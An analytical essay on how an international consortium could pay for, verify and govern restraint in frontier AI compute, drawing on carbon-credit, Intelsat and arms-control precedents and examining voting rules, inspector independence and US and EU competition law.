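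Carbon credits for destroying the greenhouse gas HFC-23 came close to a real test of paying for restraint. HFC-23 is a waste product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant that the Multilateral Fund pays countries to phase out. Under the Kyoto climate treaty, factories in developing countries could earn credits by cutting emissions and sell those credits to countries and companies with targets to meet. Each credit represented one tonne of carbon dioxide. HFC-23 was counted as 11,700 times as harmful as carbon dioxide, so destroying one tonne of it earned 11,700 credits.

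Öko-Institut (2005), a German research institute, warned that the credits could bring in more than the refrigerant cost to produce, and that companies might build new plants only for the credits. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, says in *Subsidies for super greenhouse gas manufacture must be eliminated* that buyers spent several billion euros on about 260 million of these credits, equivalent to only about 22,000 tonnes of gas. If "several" means three billion, buyers paid around €135,000 a tonne for a job that EIA says has minimal costs. Indian producers reported earning twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant, according to Mongabay's *Carbon credit market for HFC-23 racked by fraud* (2011).

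The plants seem to have responded as the institute feared. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found from the plants' own data that they produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it. The rules of the credit scheme also seemed to be the main influence on how much refrigerant they made. EIA (2010) describes two plants that produced waste gas at a higher rate once they could claim credits. The scheme had safeguards against such behaviour, but *Perverse incentives under the CDM: a comment*, an academic response to Schneider, concludes that they failed.

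In Scientific American's *U.N. Body Probes Cases of Paying Greenhouse Gas Emitters*, the chairman of the scheme's board defends the large number of credits by pointing to the gas's potency, and says that doubts the board could act on had emerged only recently. Ten of the 19 plants had already accounted for 66% of the scheme's credits sold into the European Union's carbon market in 2009. Such a scheme can waste most of its money even if only a few parties expand.

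If an H100 chip costs $31,000 and lasts four years, owning one costs about $7,750 a year. A consortium that paid more than that per year for each idle chip would make it profitable to buy chips and never switch them on.

Schneider's remedy was a strict benchmark for how much waste gas a plant could claim credits for. A compute consortium could likewise pay only for chips that a party owned before the scheme was announced, and keep the rate close to the party's real costs. But an old baseline would underpay companies that were growing anyway. Anthropic's total compute spending in the first half of 2025 was 26% of what it spent a year later, so a 2025 baseline would cover about a quarter of its current costs. A recent baseline would give companies more time to expand in anticipation of payment. A bond avoids the problem because nobody earns anything by owning more chips.

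### Restraint that would have happened anyway

A consortium that had paid for Anthropic's six-week delay would have paid for something the company was going to do anyway. If half the weeks of delay a consortium paid for would have happened without payment, each week that the payments actually added would cost twice the advertised price.

The consortium cannot rely on developers' own accounts of the training runs they had planned, because developers would have reason to exaggerate. Signed contracts for chips or data-centre time are better evidence, though a company that expected payment could sign cancellable orders to make its plans look larger. To prevent this, the consortium could count only non-cancellable commitments made before a fixed date.

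A consortium could also pay only for restraint that developers have said they won't undertake alone. In thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company will host embedded evaluators even if other developers don't, but will slow down significantly only if the whole industry does. Paying for industry-wide restraint would therefore be less likely to reward something Anthropic was going to do anyway.

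### Pledges that take effect together

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the dilemma facing Anthropic and other AI companies. Each company may prefer a world in which everyone slows down, but a company that slows down alone loses ground. An assurance contract addresses this risk by binding each party to its pledge only once enough others have signed.

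In an example with six developers, each developer scores 0 if all six race, 10 if all six hold back, −5 if it holds back while another races, and 15 if it races while the rest hold back. Without a contract, each does better by racing, whatever the others do. Under a contract to hold back that takes effect only if all six sign, a developer that signs gets 10 if the others sign and 0 if they don't, while one that refuses gets 0 either way, so refusing gains it nothing.

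If the agreement took effect once five of the six developers signed, a developer that expected the other five to sign would get 15 by staying out. The five that signed would get −5 each and regret signing. Requiring all six signatures prevents this but lets any one company block the agreement. The threshold should therefore be the size of the smallest group that would still be better off restrained while the others race, if such a group exists.

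In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) propose something close to an assurance contract. When a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work. Other developers hear about it and pause related work until they have adequate precautions in place. No developer has to pause alone. However, a developer whose model might fail has a reason to test it less thoroughly, so the scheme would need independent testers.

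An assurance contract also does not stop signatories from cheating once it takes effect, so the consortium would still need inspections and bonds. It could link its contracts with developers and contributors so that the limit begins only when enough developers have signed and posted bonds and contributors have filled the escrow account. This would protect contributors who fear being the only ones to pay. Ecuador's Yasuní fund set a similar minimum and still failed, since a minimum gives people no reason to contribute if they doubt that others will.

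Offering payments may reduce the number of contributors. *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy* (Harstad, 2012) considers a group of countries that cuts its fossil fuel production, which raises the price and leads outsiders to produce more. It proposes that the group buy foreign deposits and leave them in the ground. The best deposits to buy are barely profitable ones, because their owners will sell them cheaply. Outsiders then have few deposits left that would become profitable if the price rose slightly.

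Countries that expect to be paid well for restraint have less reason to join the coalition that pays for it. In a simple version of Harstad's model of a climate coalition, with identical countries, only three join when there is no market in fuel deposits. The number falls to two if the coalition must compensate outsiders for all their losses, but full membership is possible under some conditions if it must compensate only fuel producers. A compute consortium should likewise be careful not to pay reluctant developers so much that willing ones also hold out.

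The case for buying chips is also weaker than the case for buying coal deposits, because factories will make more chips when the price rises, while the amount of coal in the ground is fixed. A consortium that bought older data centres would therefore need a limit on new chips as well, or some of its money would go towards replacing what it had bought. Harstad notes that countries might also search for new deposits just to sell them, and might nationalise the ones they had sold. He suggests leasing where nationalisation is a threat.

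Payments between the leading powers may be unnecessary. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, both countries gain from a mutual pause without being paid, because it lowers their risk of catastrophe and their development costs, and neither falls behind an advancing rival. If those assumptions hold, contributors would do better to fund inspectors for the leading powers and reserve inducements for states that see less benefit in a pause.

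### Sharing benefits and trading permits

Most proposals for bringing in those states rely on benefits in kind. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that an international body could make access to AI technology or computing resources conditional on participation. It also suggests that members penalize countries the body has not certified by refusing to import their AI, much as states refuse flights from countries without approved aviation standards.

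*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single international organisation to develop advanced AI while everyone else observes a moratorium. Member states, including those without access to the internal research, would get a say over the technology and an equitable share of its benefits. The paper calls this inclusive membership a core incentive for states. The value of membership depends on the organisation developing something useful, so states would accept the restriction now without being sure of benefiting later.

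Other texts give less detail on how the sharing would work. A draft article in Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) commits states to "collaborate in good-faith" on distributing the benefits of safe AI globally, but it specifies no amount, recipient or penalty, so no one could show that a state had broken it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) reviews earlier security agreements and finds that they often offer states clear benefits for joining or remaining. Scholefield, Martin and Barten's *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews the AI proposals made since 2023 and treats benefit sharing and trade restrictions as the main inducements.

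Benefit sharing suits states that have no frontier developer because it gives them something they could not easily obtain on their own. It offers little to the United States or China, which would supply most of the benefits.

The agreement is easier to enforce if the benefit can be withdrawn quickly. If the benefit is access to a model running in the supplier's own data centre, the supplier can cut it off within a day, so the recipient has something to lose for as long as it stays in the agreement. Chips are harder to take back once they have crossed a border, and the recipient could use them to break the limit. A shared data centre on neutral territory would be easier to control than exported chips. However, a supplier can also withdraw a revocable benefit over an unrelated dispute, as Congress nearly did with North Korea's oil, so the agreement would need to list the only grounds for cutting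 it off.

*AI Cap-and-Trade*, a January 2026 paper, instead proposes a scheme in which companies would pay each other. In a typical cap-and-trade scheme, a regulator fixes the total and issues permits, and companies with spare permits sell them to companies that need more. The paper applies this idea to FLOP and derives mathematically that profit-seeking companies would use fewer FLOP than without the scheme. It also finds that some participants could end up better off. The payments for restraint would come from the developers that used the most compute, so a consortium would not need contributors to fund them.

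The paper's main concerns are efficiency, access for smaller companies and the environment, and its results come from a theoretical model. A cap on the industry's total compute leaves a serious safety gap, because the richest developer could buy enough permits for the largest training run in history while everyone else cut back enough to keep the total within the limit. A consortium could prevent this by also capping each run, but that would restrict the companies willing to pay the most for permits and so reduce what the others earned by selling them.

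## Membership, votes and control of the money

Someone must decide when to pay out money held in escrow or pledged through performance bonds, and a consortium's charter assigns that power. The charter must specify who may join, how votes are weighted, who certifies compliance, who releases funds, who settles disputes, and how the staff stay independent of the governments and companies that pay them.

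The compute limit may not belong in the charter. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website If Anyone Builds It, suggests that numerical thresholds could stay outside the treaty text. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly left the details of inspections for each country to settle with the IAEA. Because a FLOP cap has to keep changing, the charter should at least name who may change it and by what vote.

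### Who may join

*Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), has the widest membership of the proposals. CFG wants the G7 countries to back an International Compute Governance Consortium, open to all countries and governed jointly by its members. Owners of large computing clusters in member states would report where the clusters are, how powerful they are, who uses them and for what. They would also report transfers, especially to non-members. The consortium would collect this information in a Global Compute Registry, define thresholds above which training counts as high-risk, and write standards for using compute responsibly.

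Despite its name, this consortium would not pay for restraint or enforce a limit. CFG leaves control over access to compute to a possible later organisation, and gives no budget, contribution formula or voting rule. Open membership makes sense for a registry, because each missing country leaves a gap in the data and joining requires little of members. Open membership is harder to arrange once members have to pay or limit their own compute.

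The countries whose membership matters most are also the least willing to join. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion column, describes a call by 20 countries and the European Union to keep AI under human control, possibly through a global oversight body. The United States, China and India did not sign. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, argues that no large AI power has a real incentive to offer terms the others could accept. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek translation of an essay for Foreign Affairs, sees little hope of a binding US–China treaty for now. He instead proposes an international AI standards body modelled on the boards that govern global finance.

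A consortium could start without those governments by inspecting developers that volunteer, but it would then have to decide whether companies may be members. In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body modeled on FINRA, which oversees American brokers and is funded mainly by their fees. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea, but the paper itself calls for Congress to create a new expert agency. FINRA has thousands of member firms, so it depends little on any one of them. In a body of six frontier developers with equal votes, each would hold a sixth of the votes on rules for itself and its five main rivals. It seems safer to let companies fund the consortium without giving them a vote.

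### Votes and vetoes

Contributors will probably expect votes in proportion to their money, but a member's share of the votes is a poor guide to its power. Suppose three contributors hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the votes, and a decision needs two-thirds. No decision can pass without the largest contributor. The other two have equal influence, since either can supply the missing votes, although one pays 50% more than the other.

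Consensus gives every member a veto, which suits contributors but makes it less certain that recipients will be paid. If each of ten contributors has a 3% chance of blocking a given payment for some unrelated reason, the payment goes through 0.97¹⁰, or 74%, of the time. All four payments in a year go through only 30% of the time. If it takes three objectors to block a payment, each payment goes through 99.7% of the time. These figures assume that contributors object independently. In a diplomatic crisis several would probably object at once, so the true advantage of the three-objector rule is smaller.

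A veto also lets a member preserve the default outcome, which is how work on KEDO's reactors continued for a year after its oil deliveries stopped. A charter should therefore state, for each decision, what happens if the members cannot agree.

### Intelsat's rules

The fullest proposal for an international AI project takes its structure from Intelsat, which ran the first global network of commercial communications satellites. Governments set up Intelsat in 1964 under interim rules, initially with the official status of a consortium. Comsat, the company that represented the United States, began with 61% of the shares and could block any important decision. Governments met in Washington in 1969 to negotiate permanent rules (*Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements for the International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium*, 1969). The resulting *Agreement relating to the International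 Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) came into force on 12 February 1973.

Under the permanent rules, each member, usually a national telephone company or ministry, supplied capital and held an investment share in proportion to its use of the satellites. The initial ceiling on capital was $500 million, which the board could raise by up to 10% on its own authority. A member with 5% of the traffic thus owned 5% of the system and had to supply up to about $25 million.

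The largest investors each had a governor on the board. Groups of small members from the same region could share one, up to a total of five such governors. Votes broadly followed investment shares, but no governor could cast more than 40% of them, and the other governors divided any surplus equally. If the board could not agree unanimously on a matter of substance, it had two ways to decide:

- at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes between them could carry the decision, or
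- all but three of the governors could carry it, however few votes they had.

The second route limited the largest member's power more than the 40% cap did. A member with 40% of the votes could still block a two-thirds majority alone. Under the second route, 17 governors on a board of 20 could outvote it, so it needed three allies to block a decision.

A compute consortium could copy these voting rules, but it should not tie votes to use. Intelsat gave the most votes to its heaviest users, who had the best reason to want a good satellite network. If a compute consortium set shares by the number of chips each member used, the members with the most to lose from a limit would have the most votes.

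Intelsat's formula let control shift as other countries used the satellites more, and by the late 1990s the American share had fallen to about a fifth. Private operators were competing with Intelsat by then, and in November 2000 its members agreed to turn it into a company. Intelsat transferred its satellites and business to the new company in July 2001, leaving a small intergovernmental organisation to make sure the company kept its public service commitments. The treaty amendments formally took effect only in 2004. Members could privatise Intelsat because investors wanted its satellites and business. An inspectorate would own mainly confidential records, and its charter should forbid anyone to sell them.

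### Forethought's version of Intelsat

*An international project to develop AGI*, from the research group Forethought, applies this structure to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. Forethought presents the plan as work in progress, and its author has become more hesitant about it since first writing it.

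The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply chain. Taiwan and China would not be founders but could invest later. Members would contribute money, goods or services, hire one or more companies to build AGI, and share the profits in proportion to their investment. Members would need the project's approval to train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP outside it, and oversight would have to confirm that the model could not automate much AI research. The project could change that threshold over time.

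The United States would own 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries and to companies, whose shares would carry no votes. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or how to enforce the agreement, would need two-thirds.

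That threshold may restrain the United States less than it appears to, because the draft treaty does not specify whether two-thirds means two-thirds of all the equity or only of the equity that can vote. If it means the latter, the United States could make major decisions alone until someone buys the 23%, since it would hold 52 of the 77 points that could carry votes, or 67.5%. The same would be true if companies bought nearly all of the 23%, because their shares have no votes. Forethought's main text also requires the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, which would force the United States to win over five others, but the draft treaty omits this rule. With Intelsat's 40% cap, the United States could not make even ordinary decisions alone, but Forethought doubts that the United States would accept less influence than the proposal gives it.

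The plan also gives non-members part of the profits and access to some models if they stay in good standing, which means not training above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission and not attacking members. Half of the 10% of profits reserved for countries in good standing is divided equally among them, and the other half is divided by population. If the project made a profit of $100 billion in a year and 190 countries qualified, each would receive about $26 million from the equal half. A country with 1% of the eligible population would receive another $50 million. A country that lost its good standing would also lose all AI-related trade with the members.

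The members who decide which countries are in good standing also receive these benefits, so excluding a country would leave a little more for each of the others. The sums are probably too small to matter by themselves, but a member would have a stronger motive to exclude a country it considered a rival. An outside tribunal could reduce the problem by ruling on good standing.

### Members who own the product

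*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, which proposes a single permitted developer, is stricter about who may train but less specific about who would decide. Its core design includes no contribution formula or voting rule. It suggests limiting everyone else's training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP and lowering that ceiling as algorithms improve. At the trend of threefold improvement a year, a ceiling set in October 2023 would by now have fallen to about 4 × 10²² FLOP. Signatory governments would require cloud companies to block larger training runs and would check each other's enforcement. They could also keep a directory of chips and refuse to export advanced ones to non-signatories or to members that broke the rules.

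MAGIC would begin with models no more capable than existing ones and build more capable ones only after proving the first ones safe. If it could not, it would stop and wait for new evidence. Whoever judges the proof would therefore have a heavy responsibility. Members would have a reason to want a lenient judgment, because they would be waiting for the medical discoveries and profits the project had promised them.

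The members of Forethought's project would be in a similar position. In both plans, the limit on everyone else protects the members' product from competition. This makes it easier to raise money for enforcement, because each member expects a return. But it also gives members a commercial reason to be strict with outsiders and lenient with the joint project. The body that checks outsiders would also be competing with them.

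The free-rider problem would give members of a consortium that only financed compute limits and checked compliance less reason to contribute. They would also have less reason to bend the rules, because the consortium would have no product to protect. The main exception is a contributor that is also a developer, which might welcome a finding against a rival. The charter should bar such a contributor from voting on its own case or that rival's.

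Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare an international monopoly, a non-proliferation regime and a regime based on verification. They conclude that it is too soon to tell which is most feasible, but that some steps would be worth taking under all three. Better inspection is a plausible example, since even MAGIC's members would have to check one another.

Just Security's *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for the United States and China. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that frontier development and deployment can be constrained in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. If both arguments are right, the two governments would need a trusted auditor more than payments, and the hard part of the charter would be appointing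 that auditor.

### Should one body both certify and pay?

The main argument against having the same body pay and inspect is that a payer has a stake in the finding. Contributors save money by finding a breach if withheld funds return to them, but they lose by finding one if they have already spent heavily on the arrangement, as KEDO's members had on the reactors. Separation also protects inspections from funding disputes, as it did at Yongbyon, and helps keep a developer's secrets from rival contributors.

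*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes separate arrangements for monitoring, access to chips and AI development. An international agency would monitor how states regulate frontier AI. An agreement would keep advanced chips from states without a certified system of regulation. A partnership between the United States, its allies and companies would develop AI. The agency's inspectors would therefore have no chips or models of their own to sell.

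One reason to have the payer also do the inspecting is that it may inspect more carefully when its own money is at risk. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer owned by the AI companies it insures. The insurer would enforce standards, organise peer reviews of incidents and pool safety research. Each company would have a reason to care whether the others were careful, because it would help pay for their accidents.

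Insurers have a reason to inspect carefully, because lax inspections lead to claims they must pay. This incentive does not carry over well to a consortium that pays developers for restraint. The consortium owes payment when its inspectors find no breach, so it saves money whenever they report one, even falsely. It would therefore be biased towards strictness, and developers would expect that.

Speed is a better reason for combining some of the powers. Scholefield and colleagues want an international network of AI safety institutes to oversee audits and to have the authority to pause development. Since a million chips can finish a very large training run in about two weeks, a second body that took a month to consider the evidence might act too late. This is a reason to let inspectors order a halt, but it doesn't extend to payments, which can wait a few weeks without much harm.

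A reasonable compromise would be a single charter with two separately funded branches. One branch, the inspectors, would certify compliance and could order a temporary halt. The other, a treasury, would hold the money and pay whenever it received a certificate, without re-examining the facts. KEDO's board was free to judge compliance for itself, and contributors will want the same freedom in case a developer or state does something objectionable that the limit does not cover. But that freedom would make payment less certain, so contributors would have to promise more money to create the same incentive. A developer that expects a one-in-five chance of losing its payment despite complying will value a promised $100 million at $80 million. Contributors would have to promise it $125 million to match the incentive of a guaranteed $100 million.

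### Staff and disputes

A certificate is worth little if a contributor can dismiss the person who signs it. In 2002 the United States, which provided 22% of the budget of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, led a campaign to remove its director-general, José Bustani. The United States accused him of mismanagement. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which might have complicated the case for war. Members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The following year an international administrative tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not get his job back.

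The charter could make it harder for members to pressure the chief inspector by setting a single term of, say, seven years, and by allowing dismissal only after a tribunal has found serious misconduct. With a single term, the chief inspector would not need to please members to be reappointed. The consortium should also employ its inspectors directly instead of borrowing them from governments or developers, because borrowed staff usually want to return to their old employers. Rules on inspectors' shareholdings and later jobs should cover both the companies they inspect and those companies' rivals.

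Members should agree on who can judge disputes before any arise. Under Intelsat's permanent rules, each side named one arbitrator, and those two chose a third from a list of lawyers that the member governments had approved in advance. A consortium could use the same method for disagreements over inspection findings, but its list would also need technical experts. Contested money should stay in escrow until the tribunal rules, and the tribunal should have a short deadline so that neither side gains by delay.

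### From inspection report to payment

The following procedure is an illustration with invented numbers. Eight contributors promise a developer $1.2 billion a year, in four payments of $300 million, for keeping its research compute below a cap. Contributor A supplies 40% of the money, B 25%, C 15% and five smaller contributors 4% each. Each contributor's share of the votes equals its share of the money. The inspectorate has its own budget, and the developer has no vote. Deadlines run from the end of each quarter.

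| Step | Deadline | Can one contributor block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors deposit a full year's money with a bank | Before the year begins | Yes, by not paying |
| Inspectors visit the data centres and report | Day 30 | Yes, if it is a government that can refuse them entry |
| The developer comments, and a second team repeats a fifth of the checks | Day 40 | No |
| The chief inspector certifies compliance, a breach or no finding | Day 45 | No, unless it can dismiss or threaten the inspector |
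| Contributors may vote to stop the payment | Day 55 | No |
| The bank pays if there is a certificate of compliance and no challenge | Day 60 | Yes, if it is a government with legal power over the bank |
| Three arbitrators rule on any challenge | Day 90 | No, but it can cause a delay of 30 days |

In the vote on day 55, the payment goes ahead unless contributors vote to stop it. Stopping it takes either two-thirds of the votes from at least four contributors, or any seven of the eight contributors, whatever their share of the votes. A therefore needs at least three allies to stop a payment, and it cannot force one through against all the others. If contributors instead had to approve each payment by a two-thirds majority, A could block it alone, since the others have only 60% of the votes. Rejection is even harder in World Trade Organization disputes, where a panel's report takes effect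 unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it.

Inspectors may also miss their deadline. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a US law, which would not let an evaluator block a developer and would let the developer go ahead if the evaluator was late. If payments were also released when inspectors were late, a developer could profit by slowing them down. In this example, a late report leaves the cap in force. If the inspectors caused the delay, the bank pays half and the second team has 30 days to finish the job. If the developer caused it, the bank pays nothing until the inspectors have had access.

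No voting rule can remove the remaining vetoes, which come from control over territory, banks and deposits. A host government can deny visas or close a site. The United States can block most large dollar payments because they normally pass through American banks. A consortium that pays developers in several countries might therefore hold its money in more than one currency and place. Deposits are the hardest of the three to protect. If A refused to pay for the next year, the other seven members would have $720 million, enough for two full payments and less than half of a third. If the deposit were due a year ahead, the developer would at least learn of the shortfall before the year began, while it could still refuse to renew the agreement.

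## Competition law and the charge of favouring large companies

A payment contract between a consortium and one developer would probably raise few problems under competition law. But developers want their rivals restrained too, and rivals who agree with one another to limit their compute may be breaking US antitrust law, even if their reasons are good.

### Agreements to produce less

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal "per se". In those cases, the plaintiff only has to prove that the agreement exists, and the court won't consider the reasons for it. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff has to show harm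 to competition, the defendants can answer with benefits to competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits.

The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as an output restriction. If restricting output is the agreement's only purpose, a safety argument is unlikely to make it lawful. Companies would face much less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research and each set its own timetable.

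A cap on research compute differs from a simple cut in output, however, because developers could sell the compute they no longer use for research. Customers could then get more AI now but less capable AI later than they would without the cap. Judges are reluctant to condemn unfamiliar arrangements without examining their effects, so they might assess a carefully drafted cap under the rule of reason.

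Courts might not count safety as a benefit when judging a cap on AI compute under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because courts applying the rule of reason judge how an agreement affects competition, not whether competition is good for the public. One of the unnamed experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites the decision to argue against letting agencies trade competition for safety. Another thinks the rule of reason can handle legitimate cooperation. That seems right for joint testing, which restricts very little, but a compute cap is meant to slow competition down.

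Private plaintiffs who win such a case can recover three times their loss, and each defendant is liable for the whole amount. If a slowdown cost ten million subscribers $1 a month each, the tripled damages for one year would be $360 million.

### What would change the analysis

A limit imposed by a government carries the least antitrust risk. If Congress orders every developer to stay under a cap, the developers have not made an agreement with each other. They can also lobby for the cap together, because the Supreme Court has generally protected joint lobbying from antitrust liability since 1961.

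Informal approval from officials offers much less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had bought surplus petrol to support prices said that federal officials knew and approved. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. A voluntary accord with the White House would presumably not give AI developers immunity either.

An independent administrator doesn't remove the competition-law problem, because the developers still agree with one another when they sign. An assurance contract may make it worse, because it gives a plaintiff written proof that each promise depended on the others. The administrator could instead negotiate separate contracts that don't depend on one another, but a court might still infer a common plan if each developer knew that the others had received the same offer.

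The data the administrator holds also create an antitrust risk. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a suit accusing Atlantic City casino hotels of feeding confidential prices and occupancy figures into shared software that recommended room rates. A federal appeals court revived the suit in July, although another appeals court had rejected a similar case about Las Vegas. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), both rulings depended on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information. A compute inspectorate should therefore keep each developer's records separate and never use them to advise another developer.

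Short of a mandate, developers have four possible sources of legal protection:

| Source | What it offers | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter from the Justice Department | A statement that the department does not currently intend to challenge a described plan | Suits by customers or states, or a change of mind by the department |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The rule of reason for joint research, and single instead of triple damages if the companies notify the government | Most limits on what members research outside the joint project |
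| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | A defence against federal and state antitrust claims | Developers without the government's sponsorship, and claims under foreign law |
| New exemption from Congress | Whatever Congress writes | Conduct outside its exact terms, and claims under foreign law |

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act does not protect a joint project that restricts its members' other research more than is necessary to protect shared secrets. A compute limit restricts research in this way, so the Act would not cover it. The Act could cover a joint programme to develop verification tools, such as the one IFP proposes.

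US officials have shown little enthusiasm for a new exemption. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law is sufficient and offered to meet with any developer that has a concern. He pointed to a 2014 policy statement that lets companies share technical information about cyber threats. That statement could be a model for sharing AI vulnerabilities, but it doesn't address the pace of development. New guidance could not create an exemption, though judges in private lawsuits might find it persuasive.

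*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. In October, AI companies were asking Congress and regulators for a broad one, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, nevertheless saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He is probably right that the companies can discuss safety without a waiver, but that does not show they could make a binding promise to slow down without one.

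### When one developer pays another

Courts have already considered payments for restraint in cases involving drug companies. Suppose a company makes a profit of $100 million a year as the only seller of a drug. If a generic version appears, the company's profit falls to $40 million and the generic maker earns $20 million. If the company instead pays the generic maker between $20 million and $60 million a year to stay out of the market, both companies are better off, but patients pay higher prices.

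*FTC v. Actavis* (2013) concerned a deal between Solvay, which held a patent on a testosterone gel, and the generic maker Actavis. Actavis agreed to keep its version of the gel off the market until 2015, 65 months before the patent expired, and Solvay agreed to pay it an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years. The companies said the money was for promoting Solvay's gel to doctors. The Supreme Court ruled that such deals are neither automatically legal because of the patent nor presumed illegal, so courts must judge them under the rule of reason. Under that approach, a large payment without a good explanation suggests that the patent holder is buying off a competitor.

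AI developers would probably get less favourable treatment than Solvay, because they would have no patent dispute to settle. In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), a company that ran bar exam courses paid a rival that had agreed to leave the Georgia market. The price of its course rose from $150 to more than $400, and the Supreme Court held the agreement illegal on its face. If a frontier developer paid a competitor to postpone a model, their agreement would closely resemble the one in *Palmer*.

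Payments from governments or donors are easier to defend because the payer doesn't profit from weaker competition. They don't excuse an agreement among the recipients, but they remove one sign of a cartel. A consortium's charter should therefore allow developers' fees to fund inspections but not compensation for their rivals. Trading compute permits would also move money from one developer to another in return for restraint, so a law would have to authorize it.

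### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers nationwide. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes their claim that the companies agreed on 12 September to slow AI development, when Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's first essay on the day it appeared. The subscribers also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow" development. They say a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable, but they do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down for safety.

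The subscribers will need better evidence of an agreement, because endorsing an essay does not commit anyone to following it. Public statements can help prove an agreement. A&O Shearman's *District Court Denies Cardboard-Makers’ Motion To Dismiss In Price-Fixing Class Action* (2026) describes a September ruling that let a case proceed partly because manufacturers had repeatedly raised prices at about the same time, soon after public announcements. The AI companies' conduct has been much less uniform. Anthropic's six-week delay came more than two months after the suit, and a company can lawfully take such a step alone.

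The AI subscribers would also have to show that they lost something, in that a better model would otherwise have reached them sooner. According to Legal 500, another federal judge recently dismissed a claim that Google's search agreements had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that they would otherwise have had better search options.

The case is still at an early stage. In October, the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempts to separate itself from the case and invoke private arbitration (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge has refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*), but that is little indication of who will win. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that in a separate suit, over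 Microsoft's exclusive cloud deal with OpenAI, ChatGPT users avoided arbitration but still lost their antitrust claim.

Even if this suit fails, a consortium could face a stronger one. Its contracts would supply the signed agreement that the present plaintiffs lack.

### European law and directors' duties

A US exemption would not protect developers in the European Union. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union specifically bans agreements that limit "technical development", and fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. The law firm Mayer Brown notes, in a discussion of pricing algorithms, that regulators don't have to prove a formal agreement, since coordinated conduct or an exchange of information can be enough.

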